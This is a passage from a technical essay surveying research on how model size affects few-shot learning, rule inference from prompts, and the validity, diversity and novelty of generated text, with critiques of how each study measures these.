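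On eight datasets with flipped labels, the models kept switching between following the examples and giving the usual labels. How often they did each depended on their size. On a set of long film reviews, for instance, the small models consistently gave the usual labels, while the large ones often followed the examples. But the large models could also suddenly lose the ability to follow the examples and then regain it.

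Another test shows how abrupt the changes were. The examples are simple sums whose answers run 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the next sum breaks the sequence. After "8 − 7", "1 + 1" and "192 − 189", a model might see "68 − 60". The correct answer is 8, but a model that continues the count answers 4. OLMo3 32B got 81% of these right after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary benchmarks were stable throughout.

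Wen and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations. The swings also appeared in the probabilities the models gave to the right answers, so an all-or-nothing score didn't cause them. One further step of training barely changed the behaviour, and averaging the weights of five saved copies reduced the swings but didn't remove them. They think that shallow and general methods compete for the model's limited capacity, and that the most recent training data may determine which one prevails. A small experiment supports the claim about data. When they continued training the 32B model on text chosen to favour either arithmetic or counting, its behaviour settled in the intended direction.

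The counting test also complicates the idea that larger models just pay more attention to the prompt. A model has to let the prompt override its training to follow flipped labels, but it has to ignore a misleading pattern in the prompt to do the sum. The larger models succeeded more often at both kinds of test, so they don't seem to be simply more distractible.

Some of the larger models' advantage may come from the extra computation used to train them. After the same amount of training text, a 32B model has used about four and a half times as much computation as a 7B model. When Wen and colleagues compared models trained with equal computation, the larger ones showed no advantage.

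These results make any comparison based on one copy of each model less certain. If a 62B model fails a flipped-label test and a 540B model passes, part of the difference could come from when training stopped. Similar results across several model families make it unlikely that chance explains the whole trend. A copy that does well on one dataset may not do well on another. Across saved copies, scores on two sets of film reviews had a correlation of only 0.43, and scores on sentiment and topic tasks were almost unrelated. Correlations between datasets were higher in the larger models, so their method seems to have been somewhat more general.

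### Hidden rules for strings of bits

Film reviews are familiar to a language model whatever their labels. *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, the study of DNA and language models described earlier, used inputs with much less meaning. Its 100 rules transform strings of eight 0s and 1s. The researchers built them from 30 basic operations, such as flipping every bit, reversing the string or outputting whichever bit is more common, and some rules apply two operations in a row. In the prompts for the Qwen3 language models, two randomly chosen digits stood for 0 and 1, a third separated the examples, and there were no arrows or instructions.

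Each doubling of the number of examples raised accuracy by about the same number of points. The accuracy of the smaller Qwen3 models rose and fell between 4 and 16 examples, then improved up to 128. The baseline of always giving the most common answer didn't improve with more examples, and every Qwen3 model larger than 0.6B clearly beat it with 128.

The best Qwen3 model reached nearly 35%, while the Evo2 family of DNA models passed 40% at both 7B and 40B. Those two sizes scored almost the same, so the benefit of size seems to have levelled off. There are only 256 eight-bit strings, which means that a prompt with 128 examples contains half of all possible inputs with their outputs. Even then, the best models got most of the remaining cases wrong.

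The Qwen3 and Evo2 models did best on rules that depend on little of the input. Both families were nearly perfect when the output was always the same. When the output depended on four of the eight input bits, Qwen3 14B scored below 20% and Evo2 40B still scored above 40%. A model's average score across rules can rise because it masters more of the easy rules, without improving on the hard ones.

Qwen3 14B managed the simplest rule, copying the input unchanged, in only one of eight trials. Yet Qwen3's base models copy without difficulty when the examples have arrows and line breaks between them, which a person who had worked out the rule wouldn't need. Writing the strings with 0s and 1s also greatly improved the scores, probably because the training data included exercises with bits. So although the study presents its results as evidence of task learning, the model's success depended heavily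 on whether the prompt looked like something from training.

### When training produces a general method

Nobody can list all the tasks in a language model's training data. Some researchers therefore train small models from scratch on artificial tasks, so that they know exactly how many tasks the models have seen and can test the models on new ones.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) used linear regression in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each task was a hidden list of eight weights, $w$. The prompt gave up to 16 examples, each pairing an input $x$ with the output $w \cdot x$ plus some noise, and the model had to predict the output for a new $x$. The training data reused a fixed pool of tasks, $w_1$ to $w_m$, with new inputs each time.

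A model could deal with this in two ways. It could memorise the pool and work out which task the prompt is probably using. Its estimate of the weights would then be an average of the stored tasks,

$$\hat{w} = \sum_i p_i w_i, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w_i \cdot x_j)^2\right)$$

where a stored task counts for more if it fits the examples better. This is the Bayesian account of few-shot prompting in exact form, and it gives the best possible predictions on the training tasks. On a new task it can only mix the old ones. Alternatively, the model could calculate the weights from the examples alone, using a standard method called ridge regression:

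$$\hat{w} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

Here the rows of $X$ are the example inputs and $y$ contains their outputs. The formula doesn't use any stored task, so it works equally well on new tasks.

The models switched from memorising to a general method when the pool of training tasks grew from 16,384 to 32,768. Longer training pushed models with smaller pools towards memorising and models with larger pools towards the general method, even though memorising would have scored better on the training tasks. A model can therefore learn a general method from a limited set of tasks, which would be unexpected if models only recognised familiar tasks.

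Raventós and colleagues found that a small model began to generalise when trained on somewhere between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Adding layers or width to that model raised the number of tasks it needed, though widening the larger model made no further difference. A bigger model can therefore be more likely to memorise the same training data, perhaps because it has more capacity.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) found that learning from the prompt and recognising a task use separate circuits, at least in the small models it examined. Each task was a random source of symbols, in which the chance of each next symbol depends only on the current one. The general method, which learns from the prompt, uses a version of the induction head described earlier. The memorising method uses what the researchers call a "task recognition head",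 which pools evidence from the whole sequence to identify the source and then retrieves its stored probabilities.

Which mechanism won depended on the number of sources in training:

- With fewer than about 94, the model memorised them.
- With between about 94 and 7,000, it generalised for a while and then memorised if training went on long enough.
- With more than about 7,000, it seems to go on generalising indefinitely, though Gibson and colleagues had to estimate this limit from the trend.

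The lower limit depends on which of the two circuits forms faster. Slowing the formation of the induction head roughly doubled the limit, and making memorising easier raised it about tenfold. The upper limit seems to depend on how much the model can store. In a simplified version of the memorising circuit, removing one layer from the part that retrieves the probabilities cut the limit by a factor of ten.

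Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, returned to the regression problem and argued that the number of tasks isn't what really matters, and that generalising is "really just underfitting the memorizing solution". They studied kernel machines, a simpler kind of learner that can be analysed mathematically. These learn simple parts of the memorising solution before complicated ones, and the simple parts are close to ridge regression. So a general method appears partway through training, and further training replaces it with memorised tasks.

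The complicated parts depend on irregularities in the pool of tasks, such as how far its distribution departs from a bell curve. Turnbull and Simon got a simple network to generalise from only four carefully chosen tasks, with no sign of memorising after a billion training samples. They also trained transformers, the usual design for language models, on 256 tasks. Removing one kind of irregularity from the pool kept the transformers generalising throughout training, while only reducing it delayed memorising.

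The studies differ on what would happen if training continued indefinitely. Turnbull and Simon expect their models to memorise the tasks eventually, while Raventós and colleagues saw no drift towards memorisation above their turning point, even with four times as much training. Limited storage may explain the difference, since a transformer can't memorise every task if it lacks the capacity to store them all.

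These results are hard to convert into predictions about GPT-3 or Qwen3. Regression tasks can be counted because each is a list of eight numbers, but nobody has a good way to divide the web into tasks and count them. The results do give reason to expect that the effect of size depends on the training data. A large model trained on a narrow set of tasks could be excellent at recognising familiar tasks but poor at learning new rules, and a smaller model trained on a more varied set could be the reverse.

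### How far a flipped label is from a new kind of problem

When a model follows flipped labels, the pairing between inputs and labels in the prompt must have changed its answers. This rules out the idea that large models only ever use examples to identify the topic and format. But the task requires little learning, because the model can already distinguish good reviews from bad ones and there are only two ways to assign the two labels. Reversal is also familiar, because people write sarcastically, set exercises on opposites and play games in which yes means no.

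A model could even pass the test by recognition alone. Suppose it treats "sentiment with the labels reversed" as a known but rare task, with initial odds of a million to one against it. Suppose also that a large model classifies reviews correctly 90% of the time and gives a probability of 0.9 to the label it predicts. In ten flipped examples, about nine labels will contradict its predictions and one will match. Each contradiction multiplies the odds of the reversed task by 9 and each match divides them by 9, so the ten examples together multiply the odds by $9^8$, or about 43 million. The odds are then about 43 to 1 in favour of the reversed task.

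If a small model classifies reviews correctly only 60% of the time, with matching confidence, about six labels will look reversed to it and four will look normal. Its odds that the labels are flipped rise by a factor of $1.5^2$, or 2.25, so it keeps giving the usual labels. Neither model has learned a new task in this calculation, and only the large one follows the flipped labels because it is better at detecting that they are wrong.

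Performance seems to fall as training supplies less of the answer. When familiar categories were given arbitrary labels, the best models did as well as with ordinary labels. On the 16-number rule, where the model had to find the categories as well as their names, the best model scored 19 points above guessing. On the bitstrings, the best scores were a little over 40% with half of all possible cases in the prompt. These figures aren't strictly comparable because the models and scoring differ.

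Larger models usually did better on all of these tests, so size probably helps them pick up rules from a prompt. But each rule was simple enough to explain in a sentence or two, and none of the tests required a model to decide what kind of rule to look for, as a linguist must with an unfamiliar language.

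## Generating from a few examples: valid and new outputs by model size

Most of the tests so far had one right answer per question. When a model continues a list of similar items, researchers can count how many of its additions are valid and how many are new. Larger models tend to produce more of both, but the number of new items depends heavily on how many are valid.

### Breeding strings with a language model

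*Language Model Crossover* (Meyerson, Nelson and colleagues, 2023) used prompts like this for evolutionary search. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, discards the worst and combines the survivors into new candidates. The combining step, called crossover, usually cuts up two parents and joins the pieces. This works for strings of bits, but it breaks sentences and computer programs. Meyerson and colleagues used a language model to combine the parents instead.

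With strings of 0s and 1s, the method works like this:

1. Choose a few parent strings at random from the population.
2. List them in a prompt, one per line, with no instructions.
3. Sample a continuation from the model and cut it off after three lines.
4. Keep each line that is a valid string, with the right number of 0s and 1s and nothing else. These are the offspring.

For instance, given the parents 011000, 110100 and 010010, the model might add 011010. The researchers put an underscore between the bits so that each bit would be a separate token. This avoids the tokenization problem that probably hurt GPT-3 on reversed words.

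The first test of the method used six-bit strings and an 800M model from Pythia, a family of open base models built by the research group EleutherAI. With more parent strings in the prompt, the share of valid offspring approached 100%. But the number of new strings peaked at four parents, because with five the model more often repeated a parent exactly.

### The size test

Meyerson and colleagues gave eight Pythia models, from 70M to 6.9B parameters, three random nine-bit strings as parents. They sampled 20 times from each prompt and took up to three strings each time, for at most 60 offspring. They counted every distinct string that wasn't one of the parents as novel. The share of valid offspring and the number of novel ones, both averaged over 15 sets of parents, generally increased with model size.

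The models had to learn from the prompt that each string should have nine bits, since only the examples showed this. But that is a simple pattern to learn, and the sampling method may have exaggerated the differences between models. The researchers used top-p sampling with a cut-off of 0.8, which keeps the most likely tokens at each step until their probabilities add up to at least 0.8 and discards the rest.

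Suppose a small model gives the two bits a combined probability of 0.75, and gives 0.06 to the next most likely token, which would spoil the string. The program has to keep all three tokens, so it picks the bad one about 7% of the time. Over nine bits, only half the strings avoid this error. If a slightly better model gives the two bits a combined 0.81, the program discards all other tokens and the error disappears. A small improvement in prediction can produce a large improvement in validity. The researchers chose the cut-off by testing settings on the 800M model, and it may have suited some sizes better than others.

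### How validity inflates the count of new strings

A model that produces more valid strings will usually produce more new ones too, even if its strings are no more varied. There are $2^9 = 512$ nine-bit strings, and 509 of them are not among the three parents. Imagine a generator that has learned only the length of the strings and picks every valid string with equal probability. Each valid output misses any particular string with probability 511/512, so $n$ valid outputs should contain, on average,

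$$509 \times \left(1 - \left(\tfrac{511}{512}\right)^n\right)$$

distinct new strings. If 30 of the 60 outputs are valid, this comes to about 29. If 57 are valid, it comes to about 54. The number of novel strings has nearly doubled, although the generator picks its strings in exactly the same way.

A better measure is the number of novel strings per valid output. The table gives this ratio for this generator and for a narrower one that always keeps two of the bits its parents share. Three random parents agree at about two of the nine positions by chance, so a model could easily treat that agreement as a pattern. A generator that keeps those two bits can produce only 128 different strings.

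| Generator | Valid outputs | Novel strings expected | Novel strings per valid output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any nine-bit string | 30 | 29.0 | 0.97 |
| Any nine-bit string | 57 | 53.7 | 0.94 |
| Two bits fixed | 30 | 26.2 | 0.87 |
| Two bits fixed | 57 | 45.1 | 0.79 |

If a small model behaves like the generator in the top row and a large one like the generator in the bottom row, the large model produces over 50% more novel strings but repeats itself more often. Even the new measure falls a little as the number of valid outputs grows, because repeats become more likely. The fairest comparison would use the same number of valid outputs from every model, such as the first 30.

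The paper plots validity and novelty separately and doesn't report the ratio between them. Its results therefore support the claim that larger models produce more valid strings, but not the claim that their valid strings are more varied. The paper's code and the Pythia models are public, so someone could check the second claim with little effort.

### Whether offspring resemble their parents

A low ratio of novel to valid strings isn't always a fault. An evolutionary algorithm needs offspring to inherit something from their parents, and the narrower generator's strings are more like their parents. In the size test, the parents were random and had only their length in common.

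Meyerson and colleagues also tested parents that had something in common. In some prompts, each parent was all ones except for one bit, and in others, each was all zeros except for one bit. When the parents were mostly ones, the offspring had significantly more ones than zeros. The reverse was true when the parents were mostly zeros.

This tests generalisation better than a count of new strings does, because the model has to identify a property the parents share and produce strings with that property that aren't in the prompt. A model that ignored everything about the parents except their length could score very well on the count.

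The property doesn't have to be very exact, though. Suppose the parents are 011111, 110111 and 111101. A model that inferred the rule "exactly one zero" might add 101111. Another model might only match the frequency of ones, giving each bit a five-in-six chance of being a one. Sampled without a cut-off, it would write exactly one zero only about 40% of the time. With the paper's cut-off of 0.8, it would write 111111 every time, since five-sixths is more than 0.8. Both models would pass the resemblance test, but counting the offspring with exactly one zero would tell them apart.

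This test used only the 800M model, so it can't show whether offspring inherit more from their parents when the model is larger. The resemblance was strong enough to be useful. In a search for the string of ten ones, 16 of 20 runs using the language model succeeded, compared with all 20 runs using ordinary crossover and random bit flips.

Another experiment in the paper measured more precisely how the parents influence a model's output. The researchers gave each position in a six-bit string its own random probability of being a one and generated parents from those probabilities. They then compared the model's probability of a one at each position with how often the parents had a one there. The two became closer as the number of parents grew, so the model was picking up tendencies at particular positions as well as the overall share of ones.

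The order of the parents also affected the offspring. When ten-bit parents were listed from fewest ones to most, the offspring tended to have more ones than when parents were listed from most to fewest. The model was partly continuing the trend in the list, not just producing similar strings.

The paper doesn't compare model sizes on either of these tests. Running the test that has a separate probability for each position on all eight Pythia models would show whether larger models infer more from the same parents. This test also avoids the validity problem because it uses the probabilities of 0 and 1 directly, so the result doesn't depend on how many complete strings are valid.

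### Programs for walking robots

Meyerson and colleagues also compared three sizes of CodeGen, a family of code-writing models from Salesforce. The parents were short Python programs, each describing a two-dimensional robot made of joints and muscles. A simulator built each robot and measured how far it travelled in one second. The algorithm sorted the robots into a grid by height, width and mass, and kept the best one in each cell. The number of filled cells measures how varied the robots are.

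Each run used 10,000 outputs from a 350M, 2B or 6B model. The 6B model produced better and more varied robots. About 30% of its programs were valid, and validity rose only slightly with model size, which seems too little to explain the clear rise in variety. Unlike the bit-string results, these results are some evidence that a larger model's valid outputs can be more varied.

But in these runs, every successful robot could become a parent for later ones, so a small early advantage could grow over thousands of rounds. In an initial experiment with 1,000 rounds and no evolution, the 2B model did best and the 6B model did worse than expected. The researchers didn't know why. This experiment is closer to a plain few-shot test, and performance didn't improve steadily with model size.

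The layout of the prompt could matter more than the model. Changing the order of the parent programs sometimes changed the share of valid offspring by more than 50%, so the researchers averaged over the possible orders or chose one at random. The prompt normally ended with the opening line of a new function, to get the model to start writing a program. When the researchers removed that line and gave only one parent, none of the offspring were valid.

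Training data mattered as well. In a search for a formula that fits a set of measurements, GALACTICA, a 1.3B model trained on scientific text, found better formulas than a 1.4B Pythia model. GALACTICA's training data contained many more equations.

### News articles and invented words

A program can check a bit string or run a piece of code, but only a reader can judge whether a news story is plausible. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" tested news writing with all eight sizes of GPT-3. Each prompt contained three real news articles and the title and subtitle of a fourth, and the model wrote the fourth article's text. Without examples, GPT-3 often treated the opening sentence of a story as a tweet and wrote replies to it. The examples seem to have helped mainly through task recognition, by showing the model what kind of text to write.

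About 80 Americans judged each model's articles, which were around 200 words long, written for 25 headlines, and mixed with human-written ones. From the smallest model to the largest, readers correctly told human from machine 76%, 61%, 68%, 62%, 62%, 60%, 55% and 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They scored 86% on deliberately bad articles, so they could do the task when the writing was poor enough.

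Readers' accuracy at spotting model-written articles clearly fell as models grew, but not smoothly. More than half of the fall happened between 125M and 350M parameters, and readers did better against the 760M model than against the 350M one. At 175B, readers were already close to guessing, so the test could barely measure any further decline. In another test with articles of about 500 words, they again scored 52% against GPT-3.

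Plausibility is a loose kind of validity, because readers didn't have the facts behind the headlines and a false article could pass as human-written. The test also didn't measure diversity, since the researchers compared each model's articles with human ones and not with each other. The GPT-3 article that readers found easiest to spot repeats "You can change your mind" three times in a row, yet many readers thought a human wrote it.

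In the test with invented words such as "farduddle", the output has to be new in at least one respect, because no training text should contain the word with that meaning. A person wrote the first of the paper's six sentences as an example, and GPT-3 wrote the other five. For "screeg", which means to swing a sword at something, GPT-3 wrote "We screeghed at each other for several minutes". The spelling is odd, but GPT-3 put the verb in the past tense without having seen that form.

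This is better evidence of generalisation than a plausible news story, because the model had to get the word's meaning from the prompt. But there are only five sentences, all from the 175B model, and a 13B model might have written them just as well.

### Generating training data from three examples

Developers often use language models to write training data for other models, so both the quality and the variety of the output matter. In *BARE*, Zhu, Asawa and colleagues (2025) gave models three examples of a kind of text, such as spam emails or school maths problems, and had them generate 500 or 1,000 more. They tested base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 at 8B and 70B parameters.

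To measure diversity, the researchers turned each output into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated the average similarity between outputs, where lower similarity means more diversity. To measure quality, they mixed one generated item with three real ones and asked a strong model, GPT-4o, to pick out the low-quality one. The quality score is how often GPT-4o failed to pick the generated item, so random guessing would give a score of 75%.

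The 70B base model's outputs were more varied than the post-trained version's in three of the four domains where Zhu and colleagues thought the comparison was sound. On school maths problems, their average similarity was 0.313, compared with 0.421 after post-training. The exception was a set of coding questions, where the base model kept repeating phrases from the examples in its prompt. The base model's outputs were usually lower in quality, but copying real examples made them look more realistic to GPT-4o, so a high quality score doesn't guarantee that the outputs are new.

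The comparison between the two base models shows the effect of size more directly.

| Type of text | Similarity, 8B | Similarity, 70B | Quality, 8B (%) | Quality, 70B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 0.368 | 0.350 | 63.5 | 74.5 |
| Newsgroup posts | 0.155 | 0.162 | 58 | 78 |
| General knowledge questions | 0.221 | 0.209 | 62 | 77 |
| Medical questions | 0.396 | 0.603 | 39 | 31 |
| School maths problems | 0.310 | 0.313 | 23 | 44 |
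| Coding questions | 0.468 | 0.477 | 36 | 57 |

The larger model scored 11 to 21 points higher on quality in five of the six domains, while similarity hardly changed. On medical questions, it was worse and more repetitive. Zhu and colleagues consider the similarity figures for the two sets of knowledge questions too noisy to draw conclusions from, because the prompts for those sets used many different source documents.

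Except for the medical questions, this is the pattern that the calculation with 512 strings illustrates. If 23 of every 100 maths problems from one model are usable and 44 of every 100 from another, someone who counted only usable problems would conclude that the second model was more creative, although its problems as a whole are no more varied. The quality score isn't literally a share of usable outputs, but higher quality would inflate such a count in the same way.

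Higher-quality data wasn't always more useful for training. Zhu and colleagues trained a classifier to sort newsgroup posts by topic, and it was right 41% of the time when trained on the 8B base model's posts but only 29% when trained on the 70B model's. On maths problems, a model trained on the larger model's data scored 22.4%, compared with 19.2% for the smaller model's data, but it had already scored 21.8% before this training.

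Zhu and colleagues' own method, BARE, has a base model write first drafts and a post-trained model correct them. In most cases this raised quality and left diversity about the same. When GPT-4o was the corrector, drafts from the 8B base model led to better results in three domains and drafts from the 70B base model did so in the other three. On maths problems, for instance, scores were 32.8% with the 8B drafts and 35.8% with the 70B drafts. Some of the tests had only 100 questions, so small differences mean little, but the larger base model had no consistent advantage once a stronger model had corrected the drafts.

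## Whether larger models produce more diverse text

Some studies find that larger models write more varied text, and others find the opposite. Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure diversity, because the same improvement in a model can raise one measure and lower another.

Suppose a prompt has ten good answers. A small model gives one of them at random half the time and otherwise writes nonsense that it never repeats. A large model gives one of the same ten answers 95% of the time. Sampling ten outputs from each model gives the following averages.

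| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Good outputs | 5.0 | 9.5 |
| Different good outputs | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| Different outputs of any kind | 9.0 | 6.8 |

The large model looks less diverse if nonsense counts and more diverse if it doesn't, although both models choose from the same ten answers.

Most of the studies also used prompts without worked examples, so their results may not carry over to few-shot prompting.

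### Programs and stories with different meanings

In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) found that diversity rose with model size when they counted only good outputs. They turned 108 programming-contest problems into open-ended tasks by keeping the description of the input and removing the question. For example, a task might specify that the input is a list of sets of four numbers, and the model could write any program that accepts it.

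They sampled 32 programs for each task. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned something for every test input. Two programs had the same meaning if they gave the same outputs on all the tests, however different the code looked. With $K$ programs sampled, the score is

$$D = \frac{\text{number of different meanings among the valid programs}}{K}$$

The paper also defines a pairwise version, which is the share of all pairs of outputs that differ. As printed, the formula counts a valid program and an invalid one as different. Suppose a model writes the same valid program 16 times and fails 16 times. Then 256 of the 496 pairs are mixed and the pairwise score is 0.52, while $D$ is only 1/32, or 0.03. Writing the same valid program all 32 times would score 0, so the pairwise score can rise when half the programs become invalid. This is probably a slip. An appendix gives another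 formula, in which any pair with an invalid output scores 0. According to the appendix, the simple count was enough for most of the experiments.

For stories, they used 100 writing prompts and had GPT-4.1 mini rate the quality of each story and the similarity of pairs of stories. A pair's score is the product of the two quality ratings and how different the stories are.

The study compared 7B and 8B Llama models with 70B ones, keeping the prompt and training method the same within each comparison. Every model received three kinds of prompt: one with no worked examples, one with two, and one with two that included written reasoning. The examples were the same for every task and very simple, such as a program that squares a number.

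The larger models scored higher by 0.26 standard deviations on programs and 0.53 on stories. Their stories were better but slightly more alike. In the stories, variety of wording fell by 0.21 standard deviations, and variety measured with GPT-4.1 mini, leaving out quality, fell by 0.20.

The paper's raw results for natural-language writing show how much the answer depends on quality. The table gives scores out of 100 for Llama 3.1 at 8B and 70B, with two worked examples in the prompt. The post-trained versions are from the Tulu 3 series, which used the same training stages at both sizes.

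| Post-training | Quality | Variety, ignoring quality | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 28.7 → 40.7 | 71.1 → 67.8 | 6.3 → 10.1 |
| Example answers | 55.4 → 58.1 | 58.2 → 57.1 | 18.8 → 18.2 |
| Example answers, then preferences | 86.6 → 90.1 | 34.7 → 24.9 | 19.8 → 17.7 |
| Example answers, preferences, then rewards | 85.5 → 90.3 | 33.1 → 26.2 | 19.1 → 18.6 |

The base model's combined score rose with size entirely because its writing got better. The score is multiplied by the quality of both stories in a pair, so raising quality from 0.3 to 0.4 raises the score by 78% even if the stories are no more varied. In the post-trained versions, the 8B model already wrote nearly as well as the 70B model, and the larger model's combined score was slightly lower. Size still helped when quality had more room to improve. Among the Tulu 2 models trained on example answers, which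 are based on the older Llama 2, quality rose with size from 49.6 to 71.2, and the combined score rose from 11.0 to 14.5.

Two worked examples lowered both base models' diversity scores on this measure and narrowed the gap between them. Without the examples, the 8B model scored 9.9 and the 70B model 18.0. The change may be due more to these particular examples than to using examples in general.

Shypula and colleagues also divided the program score by the number of parameters and found that small models, down to about 500M, produced the most unique programs per parameter. This result is nearly guaranteed because the score can't exceed 1. If a 7B model scores 0.2, a 70B model would need a score of 2 to match it per parameter. The comparison is more useful for keeping costs down, since someone who needs many different programs may do better to take more samples from a small model. But a small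 model might run out of new programs sooner, and 32 samples are too few to tell.

### Different answers to everyday requests

In *NOVELTYBENCH*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) found that diversity mostly falls as models get larger. Their benchmark has 1,100 requests with many acceptable answers, such as "Tell me a riddle" or "List a capital city in Africa". They wrote 100 themselves and took the rest from real conversations with ChatGPT. The prompts contained no worked examples, and they sampled ten answers to each at a temperature of 1.

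Two answers count as different if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so a story doesn't count as different if only the characters' names have changed. A small language model trained on human judgements classified the pairs of answers, and its labels matched human judgements on 79% of test pairs.

The researchers also calculated a "utility" score, which takes quality into account. They imagine a user who reads the answers in order and, after each one, asks for another with probability $p = 0.8$. The score is

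$$U = \frac{1-p}{1-p^{10}} \sum_{i=1}^{10} p^{\,i-1}\, n_i\, u_i$$

where $u_i$ is the quality of answer $i$ on a scale from 1 to 10, and $n_i$ is 1 if the answer is new and 0 if it repeats an earlier one. Giving the same perfect answer ten times scores 2.2, while ten different answers of quality 3 score 3.

| Model | Utility out of 10 | Different answers out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 4.63 | 5.66 |
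| Gemma 2 9B | 3.93 | 3.25 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.77 | 3.03 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.81 | 6.74 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.24 | 5.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.76 | 5.24 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.87 | 2.49 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.39 | 3.20 |

From 1B to 8B, the Llama models gave fewer different answers, but their utility rose, as we would expect if much of the smallest model's variety was poor writing. That explanation fits the Gemma results less well. The larger Gemma models repeated themselves more and their utility fell, so better answers didn't make up for the repetition.

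Larger models do better if the user reads only one answer, but they fall behind smaller models as the user reads more, because their later answers are more often repeats. The researchers could get more variety by keeping the earlier answers in the conversation and asking for a different one. A low count of distinct answers therefore shows that a model keeps choosing the same few, though it may well be able to give others.

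Liu, Xu and colleagues (April 2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, tested 18 models on most of the same requests and on some simple questions with a fixed set of answers. They took 50 answers per question from each model. In the main text, they describe the prompt as an instruction to list as many valid answers as possible and don't mention worked examples. Their score is the total quality of all the different answers divided by the highest possible total.

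Llama 3.1 8B was the best model on average for the simple questions, Qwen3 14B for the requests researchers wrote, and OLMo 2 1B for those from real users. None of these was the largest model tested from its family. OLMo 2 1B did well by giving many different answers, about 43 out of 50, with an average quality of 2.9. Picking a model at random for each request gave about 28 different answers with an average quality of 3.6.

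These rankings also depended on the prompt. For each request, the researchers took the model that had been best at listing answers and asked it for one answer at a time instead. This achieved 14.7% of the maximum, compared with 18.5% when they used one good model for every request. Since the best choice of model changed this much between two kinds of instruction, neither trend necessarily holds for few-shot prompts.

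### Overlap with the training text

Text can also be varied without being new if a model copies from many sources. In *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using RUSTY-DAWG*, Merrill, Smith and Elazar (2024) looked for copying in all eight Pythia models (70M to 12B parameters), whose training data is public. They generated 500 documents of 1,000 tokens from each model, starting from an empty prompt. For each token, they found the longest stretch of text ending there that also appears in the training data.

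These matches averaged 4.2 tokens for the 70M model, 5.1 for the 1B model and 6.2 for the 12B model. The average was 4.7 in text that people wrote after the training data's cut-off date. The smallest models overlapped with the training data less than people do, probably in part because they put words together in ways that nobody would. The increase from 4.2 to 4.7 could just mean that the models were writing more normally, but averages above 4.7 start to look like copying.

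Much of the copied text was boilerplate. One 64-token stretch came from a software licence and appears about 45,000 times in the training data. A few such passages can noticeably raise the average. The 12B model's longest match was 376 tokens, which alone adds about 0.14 to the average of 6.2. But larger models also produced fewer new sequences at both short and long lengths, so a few licences can't explain the whole trend.

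The sampling method mattered more than size. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raised the 12B model's average match from 6.2 to 14.2 tokens, a much bigger change than going from 70M to 12B parameters. Prompting the model with 100 tokens of training text raised the average to 7.6.

A search for exact matches misses paraphrases. In *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) compared the meaning of each output with the most similar passages in the training data. They tested two small open model families, SmolLM and SmolLM2, at 360M and 1.7B parameters. To avoid counting mistakes as novelty, they kept only correct answers to school maths problems and to questions about common misconceptions. They also included a rewriting task, where an output had to be reasonably close to a reference text. They don't state in the main text whether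 these prompts contained worked examples.

In SmolLM2, the smaller model's outputs were further in meaning from the training data than the larger model's. The pattern was less clear in SmolLM. This is some evidence that novelty can fall with size even when wrong answers are excluded, but the two models' correct answers came from different sets of questions. On the maths problems, the 360M base model gave only 40 correct answers and the 1.7B model gave 394. The 40 were probably for easier problems, which might resemble the training data more or less than hard ones do.

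The correctness filter was also imperfect. For a question about what happens if you swallow gum, the reference answer is that it passes through your digestive system, but the post-trained 1.7B model generated a warning that gum can cause a blockage. The paper counts this answer as correct and presents it as an example of greater novelty, but it sounds more like the misconception the question was meant to catch.

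### Originality combined with quality

Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, combined originality and quality in a single score. Their experiment is also closer to few-shot prompting, because each base model saw the same five worked examples. The models had to finish a children's story, write a line of poetry following instructions, and solve a practical problem by using everyday objects in unusual ways.

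Originality, $O$, is the share of short word sequences in an output that don't appear in the model's training data. Quality, $Q$, is a rating by GPT-4o, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The score is their harmonic mean:

$$\text{novelty} = \frac{2OQ}{O+Q}$$

Random words would score badly because their $Q$ is low, and so would a famous poem copied word for word, because its $O$ is close to zero. Each prompt had only one output, so the score measures novelty relative to the training data, and a model that always told the same original story could still score well.

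Larger models generally scored higher. The table shows each part of the score for two OLMo base models, using sequences of five tokens.

| Task | Quality, 1B | Quality, 7B | Originality, 1B | Originality, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story endings | 0.614 | 0.766 | 0.376 | 0.374 |
| Lines of poetry | 0.400 | 0.394 | 0.324 | 0.413 |
| Practical problems | 0.278 | 0.458 | 0.505 | 0.520 |

Better quality accounts for nearly all of the gain on stories and practical problems. Applying the formula to the averages for practical problems gives 0.36 for the 1B model and 0.49 for the 7B model. If only originality had changed, the score would have stayed at 0.36. In poetry, by contrast, the larger model's lines were more original but no higher in quality.

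The researchers also compared Pythia 6.9B with Pythia 12B. The larger model scored higher on poetry and practical problems but lower on stories, where its quality fell. Its originality was equal or slightly higher on all three tasks. Merrill and colleagues had found that the 12B model copies longer stretches of text than the 6.9B model. Both results can be right, because whether a larger model copies more seems to depend on what it has been asked to write. A model writing from an empty prompt may start writing a software licence, but it is unlikely to do so after reading five children's stories.

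Padmakumar and colleagues also gave OLMo 7B five especially novel examples, which made its outputs slightly more original but slightly lower in quality. They tried this with only one size of base model, so we don't know whether novel examples increase originality more in larger models.

### How varied a model's text should be

Training pushes a base model to match the frequencies in its data, so a perfect predictor sampled at a temperature of 1 would be exactly as varied as the data. More diversity is therefore better only up to that point. A model with less variety would be missing some of the kinds of text in the data, while any extra variety would come from text that doesn't fit the data.

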